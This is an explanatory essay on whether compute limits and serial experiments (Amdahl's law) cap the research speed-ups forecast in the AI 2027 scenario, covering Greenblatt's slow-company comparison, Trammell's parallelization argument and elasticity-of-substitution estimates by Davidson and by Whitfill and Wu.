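In the later stages of the AI 2027 scenario, AI research goes 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times faster than people could manage alone. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a forum post written in response, argues that gains of this size require nearly every part of the work to speed up. That work includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking models for safety, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others. The post adds that Amdahl's law often starts to matter at speed-ups as small as twofold.

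The critic wasn't persuaded by Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument, described earlier, that choosing better experiments can make up for slow steps. The critic thought they treated progress as two factors multiplied together, when research consists of many different activities and a gain in one doesn't make up for slowness in all the rest. The critic also expected the skill of choosing experiments to arrive fairly late, well after that of carrying them out.

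Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded in the comments with a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which needs hardly any computing. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked 1,000 times as fast, Greenblatt would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster. The critic's argument about varied activities also applies to mathematics, so Greenblatt concluded that any objection specific to AI research must be about compute.

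The critic also acknowledged misreading AI 2027's definitions, under which the later systems have no weaknesses compared with human researchers. The objection still applies to the stage when AI can code but can't choose experiments well, which is the stage the five-fold estimate is for. Greenblatt agreed that it applies there but doubted it would change the result much.

People still disagree about how much good judgement can get out of a fixed number of chips. Greenblatt thought much better judgement and flawless code could make the same compute over 100 times as useful, partly because the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight friends at such companies suggests a smaller gap. Respondents thought a company made up entirely of its best people would outpace one of median people by a factor of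 6.25, with 3.25 of that coming from the choice of experiments. The tenfold and 6.25 figures may not conflict, because the first compares individuals and the second compares whole companies, but nobody has measured either.

Nobody in the exchange named a single, highly serial activity that holds research up. One commenter imagined a task that takes people 100 years while everything else takes one. The other side replied that AI research isn't like that and challenged the commenter to name such a task. The lack of an example weakens any argument that depends on a single bottleneck. The obvious candidate is the chain of runs that must happen one after another, but that chain includes parts of many activities, and neither side estimated its length.

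AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI 2027's forecasters, predicts that full automation of coding will take three to five years longer than their earlier model did, largely because it predicts smaller research speed-ups along the way. Those speed-ups apply to the years before AI can do all the coding, so the change doesn't directly revise the factor of five.

### One week, one year and fifty years

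Greenblatt's other argument starts from a slow company, which came up earlier as a way to test people's guesses. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares it with an ordinary company and an automated one:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
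| Their ability | Median at today's leading companies | Similar to today's leading companies, after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each company has about 10 million chip-years in total. The 50 years are what AI researchers would experience in one calendar year if they worked 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company could match the slow company's week of progress in a tenth of its year or less. The step from normal to automated is at least as large, so Greenblatt expects the automated company to make progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and most likely about 20 times as fast.

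The comparison is useful for asking how much labour matters when compute is fixed, but it deliberately leaves out the waiting that no resource can shorten. In 50 years the automated company could apparently finish a five-year training run. In reality it has only one calendar year, so the run would have to fit into about five weeks on 50 times as many chips. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt therefore tells readers to ignore any advantage from longer runs. One commenter raised the same problem for the slow company, which couldn't complete an ordinary large training run because it takes longer than a week.

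Adding back the steps that must happen in sequence changes the answer a lot. Suppose a project consists of 50 one-day runs, and researchers need a day of thinking before each one to decide what it should test. The normal company takes 100 days. If its researchers were 50 times slower, the project would take 2,550 days, or about 25 times as long. If they were 50 times faster, it would take 51 days, which is only about twice as fast. Slow researchers could therefore be a disaster even if fast ones would bring only modest gains, provided enough of the research has to be done in sequence like this.

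Greenblatt asks what is special about the present speed of human researchers that would make slowing them down matter far more than speeding them up. In this example, their present speed is special because they already take about as long to think as their runs take to finish. That match would generally be a coincidence, but perhaps less of one when people size their runs to fit around their working days.

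### How much research can go on at once

The automated company also has 50 times as many researchers as the normal one, and Trammell's article for Epoch AI is mainly about how many of them would be useful. Economists' usual models allow for extra researchers being less productive, but assume that enough of them can still push progress to any speed. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, make and test the improvements over several rounds.

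Trammell proposes instead that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort available or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. Trammell calls the second "parallelization technology" and gives as an example Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate their work. AI research needs it because of the serial depth of experiments, and because a million AI researchers help only if they avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results.

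Trammell takes a more moderate view than the critics, and still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, though perhaps a delayed one. Trammell also thinks AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people because copies can start with identical knowledge. If methods of dividing up research improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, progress may speed up once without continuing to accelerate.

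Trammell says this has barely been studied and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show when extra agents start to duplicate work. To distinguish duplicated work from waiting, the researchers would also need to vary the number of chips and the time limit. A group that stops improving with more agents and more chips, but does better with more time, is probably held up by runs that must happen one after another.

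### What wages and chip prices can show

Some economists estimate how far labour can replace compute, rather than timing researchers. They mainly use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If it is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on output, however much labour the company adds.

Davidson applied estimates from other parts of the economy to AI research, assuming that labour and compute start out equally important. An elasticity of about 0.7, which one study found for American manufacturing, limits research to about six times today's speed. Published estimates range widely enough to put the limit anywhere from 2 to 100 times. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 times is implausible for AI research, since manufacturing has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping one early.

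Greenblatt objected in the comments that the method's answer depends on its starting point. If the only AI researcher in the world were an average employee who thought ten times more slowly than normal, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only about four times faster. But today's companies already make progress much faster than that person would.

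Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. If companies buy far more compute per employee when chips get cheaper relative to staff, the two are probably good substitutes. Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace compute. When they instead measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all. They also assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Unlike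 surveys and diaries, this approach doesn't rely on people remembering how long they waited. But companies buy chips both to start more runs at once and to finish each run sooner, and spending data don't separate the two. The data also can't be used to estimate how much delay would remain with unlimited chips, because no company could remove that delay by buying more.

Whitfill and Wu interpret their results cautiously, and later work hasn't settled whether experiments could hold back AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still cites them for that possibility, but its model covers only AI thinking replacing human thinking and leaves compute's other roles to future research.
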